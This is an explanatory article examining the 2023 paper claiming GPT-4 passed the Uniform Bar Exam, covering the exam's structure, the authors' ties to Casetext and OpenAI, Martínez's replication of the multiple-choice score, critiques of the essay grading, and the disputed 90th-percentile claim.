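# "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" (Katz, Bommarito, Gao and Arredondo, 2023): Claims and Method

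## The exam, the authors and what the paper claimed

In March 2023, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues reported in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, had scored about 297 of 400 points on the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), the two-day licensing exam for lawyers in most US states. Each state sets its own pass mark. These ranged at the time from 260 points in Alabama, Minnesota and three other states to 273 in Arizona, so 297 would have been enough in every one of them. The authors posted this version as a preprint on SSRN, an online archive for research papers. A revised version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), appeared in a journal thirteen months later and gave the same score. Both versions describe the test as zero-shot, which means that the prompts contained no worked examples.

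A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to do this on internet text and licensed data, then adjusted it using human feedback on its answers. The paper mainly compares GPT-4 with ChatGPT, a chat interface to the previous-generation model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly gained over 100 million users in about three months. The authors calculated that ChatGPT scored 213 points on the bar exam, a failing score everywhere.

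### The Uniform Bar Exam

US states decide who may practise law, usually through their supreme courts, and nearly all require a bar exam. The typical candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education, four on an undergraduate degree and three at an accredited law school. Most also pay for a specialized preparation course. Even so, about one in five candidates fails at the first attempt.

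The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a not-for-profit organisation in Wisconsin, writes the UBE, which states first used in February 2011. According to NCBE's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, 41 jurisdictions gave the exam in 2023: 39 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Candidates earned 45,458 scores that year, about 30% of them in New York. California and Florida did not give the UBE, so passing "in all UBE jurisdictions" does not mean passing nationwide. A candidate who sat the exam in one state can use the score to apply in another. A passing score alone does not earn a licence, and many states also require a separate exam on professional responsibility, or a course or test on their own law.

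The exam has three parts and takes twelve hours.

| Part | Task | Points | Questions | Time | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam (MBE) | Multiple choice | 200 | 200 | 6 hours | 1 min 48 s |
| Multistate Essay Exam (MEE) | Essays | 120 | 6 | 3 hours | 30 min |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | Practical writing from supplied documents | 80 | 2 | 3 hours | 90 min |

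Candidates take the written part, which consists of the MPT and the MEE, on the first day and the MBE on the second. The MBE covers seven subjects equally: civil procedure, constitutional law, contracts, criminal law and procedure, evidence, real property and torts. Only 175 of its 200 questions count, because NCBE uses the other 25 to try out new material. Most questions are based on a short invented story that includes both relevant details and details meant to mislead.

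One sample question in the preprint concerns a plaintiff from State A who sues there over an accident in State C. The defendant lives in State B, and her only link with State A is a week's holiday each year. She receives the court papers in person at her office, 50 miles from the courthouse. She files an answer and amends it a week later to object that the court has no jurisdiction over her. The question asks whether the court should dismiss the case. Two of the four options give tempting reasons to say no, and a third says yes for the wrong reason. The correct answer, which GPT-4 ranked first, is yes, because she lacks "minimum contacts" with State A.

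The essays draw on a wider range of law, including family law, trusts and business associations, though any one sitting covers only six topics. Each essay question describes a situation in about a page, followed by several questions about it. In an evidence question from July 2022, a man is accused of attempted murder within a street gang, and the candidate must explain how the judge should rule on three objections to the planned testimony. The performance test is closer to office work. The candidate receives a "File" of facts, such as interview notes and police reports, and a "Library" of statutes and cases, which includes all the law the task requires and some that is irrelevant. The candidate must use these materials to write a memo, brief or letter.

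NCBE scores the MBE, while graders in each jurisdiction mark the essays and performance tests. Raw marks are then converted to scaled scores, which can be compared across sittings. By the preprint's estimate, answering about 62% of MBE questions correctly gives a scaled score of roughly 136 out of 200, which puts a candidate on course to pass almost everywhere. The MBE counts for half of the total, the essays for 30% and the performance test for 20%.

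Passing generally depends on the total score, with no minimum for any part. In New York, where the pass mark is 266, a candidate with only 116 points on the MBE can still pass with 150 on the written part. This rule helped GPT-4 a good deal, because its 157 points on the MBE left it needing only 109 of the 200 written points to pass there.

The range of pass marks is narrow. In the list that Katz and colleagues appended to the preprint, 18 of the 41 jurisdictions required 270 points and 12, including New York and Illinois, required 266. Only Idaho, Pennsylvania and Arizona required more than 270, and all three soon lowered their marks to 270, Arizona and Idaho in July 2023 and Pennsylvania in February 2024. The published version, dated April 2024, still gives 273 as the highest mark, although it was 270 by then. Correcting this favours the authors' claim, because it widens GPT-4's margin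 over the strictest states from 24 points to 27. The marks in NCBE's current list, *UBE Minimum Scores*, still run from 260 to 270.

### The authors and their interests

Daniel Martin Katz is a professor of law at Chicago-Kent College of Law, part of the Illinois Institute of Technology. He and Michael Bommarito were both affiliated with Chicago-Kent, Bucerius Law School in Hamburg, and CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics. Both also listed a company, 273 Ventures, as an affiliation. The other two authors, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo, worked at Casetext, a legal technology company. Arredondo had co-founded Casetext and was its chief innovation officer, and he was also affiliated with CodeX.

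Half of the paper's authors worked for Casetext, which stood to gain if lawyers believed GPT-4 was good at law. On 1 March 2023, two weeks before the bar exam result became public, Casetext launched CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi reported that CoCounsel could search a database, review and summarize documents, check contracts against a company's policies, extract data from contracts, draft research memos and help prepare for depositions. When OpenAI released GPT-4, Casetext confirmed that CoCounsel ran on it. Casetext said in its press release on the exam result that the implications "go far beyond passing the bar exam", and Arredondo spoke of "a new age in the practice of law".

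OpenAI gave the authors early access to GPT-4 and lent them a version of ChatGPT that could take in longer texts, which they needed to give ChatGPT the performance test. In the preprint, they thank the OpenAI team, naming Greg Brockman and Szymon Sidor, for "assistance and feedback". According to the published version, OpenAI also ran the check for contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. OpenAI used the result in its launch of GPT-4. Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper* describes the study as "part of and quoted in" the technical report that accompanied the model.

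These interests do not make the score wrong, and both versions of the paper list the two companies among the authors' affiliations. A computer marked the MBE answers against a key, which left little room for bias in the marking. But two of the authors marked the essays and performance tests themselves, so a reader has more reason to want a second opinion on those scores.

### From a failed exam to a published pass

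The project began in December 2022 with *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022), which tested GPT-3.5 on only the multiple-choice part of the exam. The model failed. Bommarito and Katz both listed only academic affiliations at the time. They bought an official practice exam from NCBE and ran the model through it 107 times, varying the settings and trying seven styles of prompt. Some prompts asked for a single answer, some for an answer with an explanation, and some for a ranking of the options. Asking the model to rank its three best choices worked best, though they could not explain why.

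With the best prompt and settings, GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing and 68% for the average human examinee. The model did about as well as people on evidence questions (63% against 65%) but far worse on criminal law (35% against 71%). Bommarito and Katz were more struck that the correct answer was among the model's top two choices 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time, a sign that it had some grasp of the material even where its first choice was wrong. They also trained the model further on 200 practice questions, but every resulting version did worse than the original.

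The 50.3% is a best case, so it is a poor baseline for judging how far GPT-4 advanced. Katz and colleagues pointed out in the preprint that the 2022 results averaged between 42% and 46% across prompts and settings. GPT-3.5 averaged 45.1% on the different practice exam that they used for GPT-4.

Bommarito and Katz ended the 2022 paper by forecasting that an AI model might soon pass the bar exam. They wrote that it was "quite possible that this will occur within the next 0-18 months", and they planned to test models on the essays and the performance test next. The forecast came true in under three months. They had based it partly on "anecdotal evidence related to GPT-4", a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The preprint instead attributes the forecast to the speed of improvement between earlier GPT models, and it changes "quite possible" to "likely". As evidence that outsiders could predict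 GPT-4's result from published trends, the forecast is therefore weaker than the preprint suggests.

News of the pass came out with GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. Ambrogi, writing when the model was "just-released", reported a score around the top 10% of test takers and described the paper as forthcoming. In a press release dated 15 March, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Illinois Tech compared the model's 297 points with the passing scores in Arizona (273) and Illinois (266), and promised that data and code would "soon be made available". Some of the first publicity therefore appeared before readers could inspect the model's answers. The release also gave GPT-4 "a 75 percent on the bar exam", but that figure is the share of MBE questions the model got right, not a mark for the whole exam.

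The authors presented the preprint as unfinished. They called both their evidence and the version of GPT-4 they tested "preliminary", and wrote that early access had brought "temporary constraints". They planned to vary the prompts and settings more systematically once GPT-4 became generally available, and to cover three simulated MBEs in the final paper.

*Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published the final paper on 15 April 2024, in an issue on complexity science and law. The scores are identical to those in the preprint, including the overall 297 points. The published version does not include the broader set of exams that the preprint had promised, and the MBE result still comes from one practice exam. Katz and colleagues now explain that they averaged three runs for each set of prompts and settings. They removed the word "preliminary" from the abstract but still refer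 to an "alpha version of GPT-4" in the body of the article.

### The exam since 2023

The NextGen Uniform Bar Exam is replacing the UBE and was first given in the last week of July 2026. According to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), 2,640 people completed it. Another 647, all in Washington State, could not take it because of a technical failure at the test site. Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, reported that 171 candidates sat a makeup exam on 3 September, while others were offered admission without an exam. The UBE's multiple-choice part, the MBE, is still widely used. NCBE (2026) counted 44 jurisdictions that gave it in July 2026, including states outside the UBE, and 44,472 people took it.

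The new exam lasts nine hours instead of twelve and drops the division into MBE, MEE and MPT. The reporter Karen Sloan described plans for it to put more weight on legal skills and less on memorizing law. NCBE lists seven of these skills, including legal research, client counseling and negotiation. Candidates receive a single score between 500 and 750, with no separate marks for sections or types of question. Many of the pass marks in NCBE's *NextGen UBE Decisions by Jurisdiction* are exactly 350 points higher than the old ones. Missouri's has gone from 260 to 610, and Connecticut's from 266 to 616. GPT-4's 297 can't be converted to a 647 in the same way, because the new exam sets different tasks and combines them differently.

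NCBE plans to give the old exam for the last time in February 2028. Illinois, where Katz teaches, switches to the new exam that month, and New York, the largest UBE jurisdiction, follows in July 2028.

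## How the 297 points were reached

Katz and colleagues reached 297 by adding three scores: 157 points for the MBE, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance test. The MBE score is much better supported than the other two, because an outside researcher later repeated the test with almost the same result. The remaining 140 points depend on the authors' own marking.

### The multiple-choice part

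The authors used a practice exam that NCBE sells. It consists of questions from past exams, spread almost evenly over the seven subjects, though no past exam used this exact set. The authors were not allowed to publish the questions, but anyone can buy them and repeat the test.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) gives the fullest account of the settings. Katz et al. sent GPT-4 one question at a time, using two prompts. Both asked the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices. One prompt also asked for reasons and a legal authority, such as a statute or case, while the other asked only for the ranking.

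Katz et al. tried each prompt at three temperatures: 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature 0 it picks the most probable one, so the same prompt should produce the same answer each time. At higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often, so its answers vary. With two prompts, three temperatures and three runs of each combination, GPT-4 took the exam 18 times.

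Software did all the marking, and only the model's first choice counted towards its score. "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" followed the approach of Bommarito and Katz's 2022 study where possible. In that study, the model was told to label its answers "First Choice", "Second Choice" and "Third Choice" so that a program could extract the letters and check them against NCBE's key. Fewer than 1% of responses used other wording, such as "My first choice is (D)", and the program had extra rules for those.

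GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and 45.1% for GPT-3.5. An early version of GPT-3 scored 34.2%, and three smaller models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Both versions of the paper describe GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT as "a 26% increase", but the lead is 26.5 percentage points, which means GPT-4 gave about 54% more correct answers.

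GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 61.1% in civil procedure to 88.1% in contracts. Its rankings of the answer choices give some idea of how far off its wrong answers were. In contracts, the correct answer was among its first two choices nearly 97% of the time. In torts, it left the correct answer out of its top three about 15% of the time, which means it ranked that answer last of the four.

Katz and colleagues converted 75.7% to a scaled score of 157. This is an estimate, because the conversion from raw to scaled scores is adjusted after each real sitting, and this set of questions was never used in one. Martínez used a conversion chart from JD Advising, a bar-preparation company, and arrived at 158.

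Martínez bought the same official materials and repeated the test with two more temperatures, 0.25 and 0.7, running each combination of prompt and temperature five times instead of three. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% over these 50 runs, almost exactly the original figure. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference, and the averages for the ten combinations all lay between 75.0% and 76.6%. The original MBE result was therefore not due to a lucky run, at least on this set of questions.

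But the two original prompts were very similar, so Martínez also tried two that differed more. The first contained only the words "Please answer the following question", then the question and its options. Accuracy fell to 70.9%. The second used the best of the original settings and added several sample questions with answers and explanations. With this prompt, accuracy rose to 79.5%. Martínez converted these results to about 150 and 164 scaled points. The two prompts differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference helped most.

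With the written score unchanged at 140, the total would be about 290 with the bare prompt and 304 with the worked examples. GPT-4 would pass everywhere with either total. But the bare prompt was more minimal than the one Katz and colleagues used and gave a lower MBE score, which counts against one of their claims. They wrote in the preprint that their findings "only highlight the floor, not the ceiling" of what such models could do, and in the published version they described their test as GPT-4 "with minimal prompting".

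### The essays and performance tests

For the written part, the authors used the questions from the July 2022 bar exam, the most recent that had been released. They converted the six essay questions and two performance tests to plain text. They then gave GPT-4 the full story with one subquestion at a time, lightly reworded as a complete sentence, rather than the whole question at once, because they had found that both GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave more detailed answers this way.

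Katz and colleagues also split up the performance tests. The first required a memo on four legal issues, so they ran GPT-4 four times, each time with the File and the Library followed by instructions for a single issue. A human candidate has to plan and write the whole memo within the time limit, and organizing information is one of the skills the test is meant to measure. Splitting the task did some of the organizing for GPT-4. They do not report how many marks this added.

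Two of the authors, "a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in multiple jurisdictions", marked the answers out of six and compared them with representative good answers, which are successful answers by real examinees that state bar authorities publish without marks. According to the paper, most jurisdictions use a six-point scale on which four or higher generally passes.

| Question | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
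|---|---|---|
| MEE 1: evidence | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| MEE 2: contracts | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| MEE 3: corporations | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| MEE 4: trusts and estates | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| MEE 5: civil procedure | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| MEE 6: real property | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| **MEE average** | **4.2** | **3.0** |
| MPT 1: memo on family law | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| MPT 2: memo on criminal law and legal ethics | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| **MPT average** | **4.2** | **2.8** |

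GPT-4 did best on the evidence question about the street gang. One subquestion was whether a detective could testify as an expert on gangs. GPT-4 listed all four conditions that the federal rules set for expert testimony and applied them to the detective's career. ChatGPT wrote slightly more but missed one of the conditions and discussed a rule the question did not raise.

The authors singled out errors in the three subquestions where GPT-4 scored lowest:

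- GPT-4 had trouble working out who should receive the assets of a trust, set up in a will, that turned out to be invalid.
- It gave the wrong answer on whether a federal court could still hear a dispute between citizens of different states after another necessary party had joined the case.
- It misclassified a future interest, a right to own property at some later time, and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, which limits how long such rights can remain uncertain.

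Katz and colleagues point out that law students also struggle with several of these topics, and that most people who pass the bar exam make errors in their essays. They add that GPT-4 often earned partial credit on its weaker answers by identifying some of the relevant law.

The authors had expected the performance test to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays. The test is set in an invented jurisdiction, and candidates must apply the law in the Library even where it differs from the law they know. To their surprise, both models mostly avoided bringing in outside law. The first task concerned a man who had moved to the fictional state of Franklin and whose wife lived elsewhere. GPT-4 correctly concluded that a Franklin court could annul the marriage but could not dispose of property outside the state. ChatGPT wrongly concluded that the court could do both.

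The two versions of the paper describe the checks on this marking differently. In the preprint, the two authors assigned "preliminary scores", and peers who saw "blinded samples" of the answers "independently" reached assessments as high or higher. The preprint does not explain what was hidden from these peers. The published version calls the samples "selected" instead of "blinded" and drops the word "independently". Neither version says how many peers there were or how many answers they read. If the authors chose the samples, the peers' agreement is weaker evidence about the scores for the answers they did not read.

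In the published version, Katz and colleagues also say more about the limits of the marking. They write that they could not replicate NCBE's grading process, and that they debated each essay score and tried to be "somewhat conservative". They encourage readers to judge the answers for themselves, and their online repository contains all the essay answers and the mark for each subquestion.

### Adding up the points

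The written score appears to be the average written mark divided by six and multiplied by the points available. This formula is inferred from the paper's tables, but it reproduces the written scores for both models.

| Part | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| MBE | 75.7% correct, scaled to 157 | 49.2% correct, scaled to 116 |
| MEE | 4.2 ÷ 6 × 120 = 84 | 3.0 ÷ 6 × 120 = 60 |
| MPT | 4.2 ÷ 6 × 80 = 56 | 2.8 ÷ 6 × 80 = 37 |
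| **Total** | **297** | **213** |

The authors seem to have rounded the averages before converting them to points. GPT-4's two performance-test marks, as printed, average 4.15, which unrounded would give 55 points and a total of 296.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score as 298. Both scores come from the same test, since OpenAI thanks Katz and colleagues for conducting the simulated exam. A footnote to the preprint probably explains the difference. In it, Katz and colleagues write that the best combination of prompt and settings on the MBE would bring the total to "298 or higher". They reported 297 because they used the average of all their runs. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training models to answer MBE questions, therefore wrongly claims that they presented only GPT-4's best performances. OpenAI also lists the 213 points under GPT-3.5, while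 Katz and colleagues attribute them to ChatGPT and treat GPT-3.5 as a separate, slightly weaker model.

Real bar exams convert written marks differently. As Martínez explains, examiners scale them so that they have about the same average and the same spread as the candidates' MBE scores. The simplest formula that does this is:

written points = average MBE score + (mark − average mark) ÷ spread of marks × spread of MBE scores

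The "spread" is the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. Under this system, the points a 4.2 earns depend on how everyone else did. Suppose, with invented figures, that MBE scores average 140 with a spread of 15, and that written marks have a spread of 0.6. A 4.2 then earns 150 points if the average written mark is 3.8, but 135 if the average is 4.4.

The paper's method could therefore have given GPT-4 too many or too few points. It does fit the convention that four out of six is a passing mark, because it converts a four to 133 of the 200 written points, which is half of New York's pass mark of 266. But the authors marked only the models' answers, so they had no human marks to calculate a properly scaled score from.

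### How much the grading matters

Martínez accepted the MBE score but argued that the marking of the written part departed from official practice in three ways. His article criticized the preprint and came out before the paper's published version.

He first objects that the authors did not report using a rubric. Official graders receive a sheet for each question that sets out the issues and the intended analysis, along with guidelines for marking the essays. Katz and colleagues relied instead on the representative good answers. Maryland, which published the ones they used, describes them as better than average passing answers but not necessarily perfect. A grader who doesn't know whether a representative answer earned a five or a six cannot easily tell what mark a slightly weaker answer deserves.

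He also objected that the two graders, though legal experts, reported no training in grading bar exams. Official graders complete standardized training before they start grading.

The third objection is that the marking was neither blind nor calibrated. Graders in a UBE jurisdiction start with the same 30 anonymous essays, which they rank and then mark, checking that they all apply the same standard. The two authors knew they were marking an AI model's work and had no such set of human essays to mark alongside it. The peers provided some check, but Martínez pointed out that they too presumably worked without a rubric or training.

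Martínez also cited GPT-4's results on other writing exams as a reason for doubt. In OpenAI's tests, it scored 2 out of 5 on each of two Advanced Placement (AP) English exams, which US high school students take for college credit, and 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. GPT-3.5 had earned the same marks on all three. This is fairly weak evidence about the bar exam, because its essays mainly test whether a candidate can identify and apply legal rules. GPT-4 also scored the maximum of 5 on the AP US History exam, which includes essays too.

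Katz and colleagues did not claim that their marks were exact. They argued that the quality of the answers, their cautious approach and the outside readers made it unlikely that any error was large enough to change their conclusion. Arithmetic can test this. With 157 points from the MBE, GPT-4 needed 113 written points to reach 270, the most common pass mark. On the paper's conversion, that is an average mark of about 3.4 out of six. Arizona's pass mark of 273 required about 3.5. GPT-4 could therefore have averaged below the usual passing mark of four on the written part and still passed the exam. Even with the 150 MBE points from Martínez's bare prompt, an average of 3.6 would have been enough for 270.

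Martínez grants that the essay scores would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn the pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad (2025)*, a study of AI on a Polish legal exam, goes further and reports that the pass "depended heavily" on the rubric and the scaling.

"Wildly inaccurate" is somewhat too strong, however. If the authors had graded every answer one mark too generously, GPT-4's written average would have been 3.2 and its total about 264. That would have been enough to pass in only 7 of the 41 jurisdictions, according to the preprint's list of pass marks. Graders without a rubric could be off by one mark out of six. But to inflate the total that much, they would have to be too generous on nearly every answer, because harsh marks would partly offset occasional generous ones. The authors' stated caution and the peers' equal or higher marks are both evidence against so large a bias.

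The pass is therefore likely to stand, but the figure of 297 is less precise than it looks, because each tenth of a mark on the written average changes the total by more than three points. Martínez did not have the essays marked again. Trained graders could settle much of the dispute by marking GPT-4's published answers, mixed with human ones, without knowing which were which.

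## How GPT-4 compared with human examinees

A pass shows only that GPT-4 met a minimum standard. Katz and colleagues compared it with people mainly by accuracy on the MBE, where it answered 75.7% of the questions correctly against a human average of about 68%. The better-known claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers has much weaker support. Its score was probably closer to the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers.

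### Accuracy by subject

Both versions of the paper give the same figures for the seven MBE subjects.

| Subject | GPT-4 | Human average | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 85.2% | 65% | +20.2 |
| Contracts | 88.1% | 70% | +18.1 |
| Real property | 79.7% | 65% | +14.7 |
| Criminal law and procedure | 81.1% | 71% | +10.1 |
| Civil procedure | 61.1% | 59% | +2.1 |
| Constitutional law | 69.4% | 72% | −2.6 |
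| Torts | 64.9% | 71% | −6.1 |
| **All subjects** | **75.7%** | **68%** | **+7.7** |

GPT-4 scored higher than human examinees in five subjects and lower in constitutional law and torts. Each subject had about 28 questions, so one question accounts for about 3.5 percentage points. GPT-4's lead in civil procedure and its deficit in constitutional law were each less than one question. Its deficit in torts was about two questions, and its lead in evidence was nearly six.

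The comparison by subject is approximate. The human averages for each subject come from Bar Now, NCBE's online study platform, so they describe people practising for the exam, perhaps early in their preparation or without a time limit. These people also don't seem to have answered the same 200 questions as GPT-4, because Bommarito and Katz used the same human averages for evidence and criminal law in 2022 with a different practice exam.

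GPT-4's overall lead over the average examinee on the multiple-choice part is better supported. Its accuracy converts to about 157 scaled points, while first-time examinees average 143.8, according to NCBE data that Martínez cites.

### The source of the "90th percentile"

Working out how many examinees GPT-4 outscored requires a distribution of scores, not just an average, and the preprint contains no distribution for the whole exam. Katz and colleagues mention the 90th percentile only in a footnote, where they write that GPT-4's total would be "approaching the 90th percentile" on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". They do not name the chart.

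OpenAI gave the figure far more prominence. It put "a score around the top 10% of test takers" in the abstract of its technical report, and listed GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5 at about the 10th in a table of exam results. OpenAI cited score distributions for other exams, such as the SAT, but Martínez found that none of its listed sources covers the UBE. OpenAI wrote in the caption to a chart that includes the bar exam that it reported the lower end of each percentile range "to be conservative".

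Others soon omitted the word "approaching". Illinois Tech's press release placed GPT-4 "in the 90th percentile", and Stanford Law School did the same on its website in April 2023. Sloan reported the percentile as the researchers' finding.

Nobody could check the figure against official data. *2018 Statistics*, published in NCBE's magazine *The Bar Examiner*, gives national score distributions for the MBE, but for the UBE it gives only the numbers of scores earned and transferred in each jurisdiction. Examinees who want a UBE percentile therefore have to estimate it from other data. JD Advising's *UBE Percentiles* recommends a chart from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own, similar bar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. The company says that percentiles "do not vary too dramatically from year to year". That may be true of exams held in the same month, but its own examples,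 230 points at the 9th percentile and 260 at the 44th, match a February exam, which is not typical.

### February and July

States hold the bar exam twice a year. Most law students take it in July, after graduating in spring, and many who fail try again in February. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and colleagues used the February 2019 Illinois exam as their benchmark. Martínez instead used the latest July chart available, from 2018.

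| Total score | Percentile, February 2019 | Percentile, July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | 44th | 27th |
| 270 | 58th | 37th |
| 280 | 73rd | 48th |
| 290 | 85th | 59th |
| 300 | 90th | 70th |
| 310 | 94th | 82nd |
| 320 | 98th | 90th |

A score of 300 was higher than 90% of February scores but only 70% of July scores. GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile in July, and it would have needed 320 points to reach the 90th.

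The difference arises because many February examinees are repeaters, who pass less often. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 examinees had taken the exam before. In February 2023, 35% of the state's repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. Nationally, The Bar Examiner reports that 41% of examinees passed in February 2018 and 60% in July. MBE Tutorial's *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), a tutor's blog post based on the Illinois data, puts a scaled MBE score of 140 at the 49th percentile in July 2018 and the 73rd in February 2019.

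The 90th percentile is therefore roughly right for one February exam in one state. It is misleading for "test takers" in general, because more than twice as many people nationally took the exam in July 2018 as in February. Weighting the two Illinois charts by those national numbers puts GPT-4 at about the 74th percentile for a full year.

### Estimates for first-timers and for people who passed

July examinees include repeaters too. They make up about 23% of the national total and score 16 points lower on the MBE than first-timers. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, quotes Martínez as saying that first-timers are the most accurate comparison group, or people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. No published chart covers either group, so Martínez estimated their scores in four steps:

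1. He took 143.8, NCBE's figure for first-timers, as the average MBE score.
2. He assumed the same average for the written part, because examiners scale written scores to match the MBE. This gives an average total of 287.6.
3. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, which depends only on the average and the standard deviation.
4. He worked out the standard deviation of total scores from New York's pass mark and its pass rate for first-timers.

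The last step uses this formula:

standard deviation = (pass mark − average score) ÷ z

Here z is the pass mark's distance from the average in standard deviations, which the share of people who failed determines. Martínez does not print the standard deviation, but his percentile table implies that it is about 35. With New York's pass mark of 266, that corresponds to a z of about −0.62 and a pass rate of about 73%.

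Martínez used OpenAI's total of 298, which is 10.4 points, or 0.30 standard deviations, above the average. On a normal curve, that score falls at about the 62nd percentile. Using 297 instead gives the 61st. To reach the top 10% of first-timers, GPT-4 would have needed about 332 points.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed all scores below 270, the most common pass mark. This excluded about 31% of first-timers. Since 62% of all first-timers scored below 298, about 31% scored between 270 and 298. Dividing that 31% by the 69% who passed gives 45%, so GPT-4 was at the 45th percentile of those who passed.

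| Comparison group | Total | MBE | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February examinees | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July examinees | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the total in the last group as the 48th percentile, which is his table's value for a score of 300. The correct result of his method for 298 points is the 45th percentile.

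GPT-4 beat most first-time examinees on the multiple-choice questions (the MBE) but was somewhat below their average on the written part. Its MBE score also depended on the prompt. It was at the 64th percentile of first-timers with Martínez's barest prompt and at the 87th with his worked examples.

OpenAI also put the older model's percentile too high, since its score of 213 is at about the 2nd percentile of first-time examinees, not the 10th. The improvement from the older model to GPT-4 was therefore about 60 percentile points instead of 80, which is still very large.

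### How reliable the estimates are

The estimate for first-timers combines a national average with New York's pass rate, so its standard deviation will be wrong if New York's first-timers are stronger or weaker than the national average. The standard deviation seems slightly too large, because total scores in Martínez's table are spread almost exactly twice as widely as scores on each part. That could happen only if everyone did equally well on both parts relative to other examinees.

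But an error in the standard deviation would change GPT-4's percentile only slightly, because its score is close to the average. A standard deviation of 30 would put it at the 64th percentile and one of 40 at the 60th. An error in the average matters more, but a five-point error would still leave GPT-4 well below the 90th percentile. It would be at the 67th if first-timers averaged five points less than Martínez assumed, and at the 56th if they averaged five points more.

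The figures for people who passed are less certain. They depend on the pass mark, and in a state that requires only 260 points, the same calculation puts GPT-4 at the 51st percentile. The 15th percentile on the written part is also probably too low, because Martínez removed everyone with fewer than 135 written points, as if they had all failed. Some of them pass because of a strong MBE score, and all of them scored below GPT-4's 140 written points. Martínez acknowledges that the assumption that they all failed is implausible but expects the errors on the two parts to balance out, which they may not. If the correlation between the two parts were 0.7, for example, GPT-4's written score would be at roughly the 20th percentile of those who passed.

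The written percentiles also depend on the authors' own marking, which Martínez criticized. He calculated that a written score nine points lower would put GPT-4 at the 24th percentile of first-timers instead of the 42nd. A score nine points higher would put it at about the 62nd. Under the paper's conversion, nine points is less than 0.3 of a mark out of six, so small marking errors make a precise percentile for GPT-4's legal writing unreliable.

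### The authors' reply

Martínez posted his critique in May 2023, and Reuters asked the original researchers about it that month. Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative, saying they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with examinees from before the Covid-19 pandemic. They added that anecdotal evidence suggested law students had learned less during the pandemic. They agreed with Martínez that scores are difficult to convert to percentiles because score distributions are not published.

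Neither reason resolves the objection about February. The July 2018 exam also took place before the pandemic, and GPT-4's score was only at the 68th percentile for that exam. The same score would reach the 90th percentile in a later July only if the strongest examinees' scores had fallen by more than 20 points. Martínez's average for first-timers comes from a 2022 NCBE article, so it may already reflect some loss of learning.

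The point about essays concerns GPT-4's score, not the people it was compared with. It is also unclear which scores the authors had thrown out, since GPT-4's 297 points include 84 for the essays. If they marked too harshly, GPT-4 deserved a higher total. But its average written mark would have to rise from about 4.2 to 4.9 out of six to reach the 320 points needed for the 90th percentile in July. Harsh marking and weaker examinees could together justify a figure somewhat above the 68th percentile, but the authors gave no evidence that these effects were large enough to justify the 90th.

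Katz and Bommarito also told Reuters that the final paper would "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding". The main text of the published version gives no percentile for GPT-4's total score and still uses the MBE averages to compare GPT-4 with people. It does not discuss Martínez's critique, though the paper lists it in the references.

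## What the result shows about legal competence

Passing the bar exam does not settle how well GPT-4 can do legal work. The published version of the paper makes weaker claims about this than the preprint did. Newer models have earned much better marks on law school exams, but they still make some of the errors that Katz and colleagues warned about in 2023.

### How the authors' conclusions changed

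In the preprint, Katz and colleagues concluded that models like GPT-4 "can meet the standard applied to human lawyers" almost everywhere in the United States. The published version does not contain that sentence. The claim was too strong because eleven states did not use the UBE, and a passing score alone does not earn a licence.

Several smaller edits also make the published version more cautious. The preprint describes the exam as "designed to evaluate" legal knowledge and skills, which the published version changes to "arguably designed". In the preprint, passing requires that a candidate "can discern" challenging legal situations, but the published version requires only "some degree of ability" to do so.

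Katz and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that many real tasks require "more knowledge and ability than tested on the Exam itself", but they left this caveat out of the published conclusion. They asked instead whether newer models would outperform GPT-4 on "a range of real life lawyering tasks", although they had not tested GPT-4 on any.

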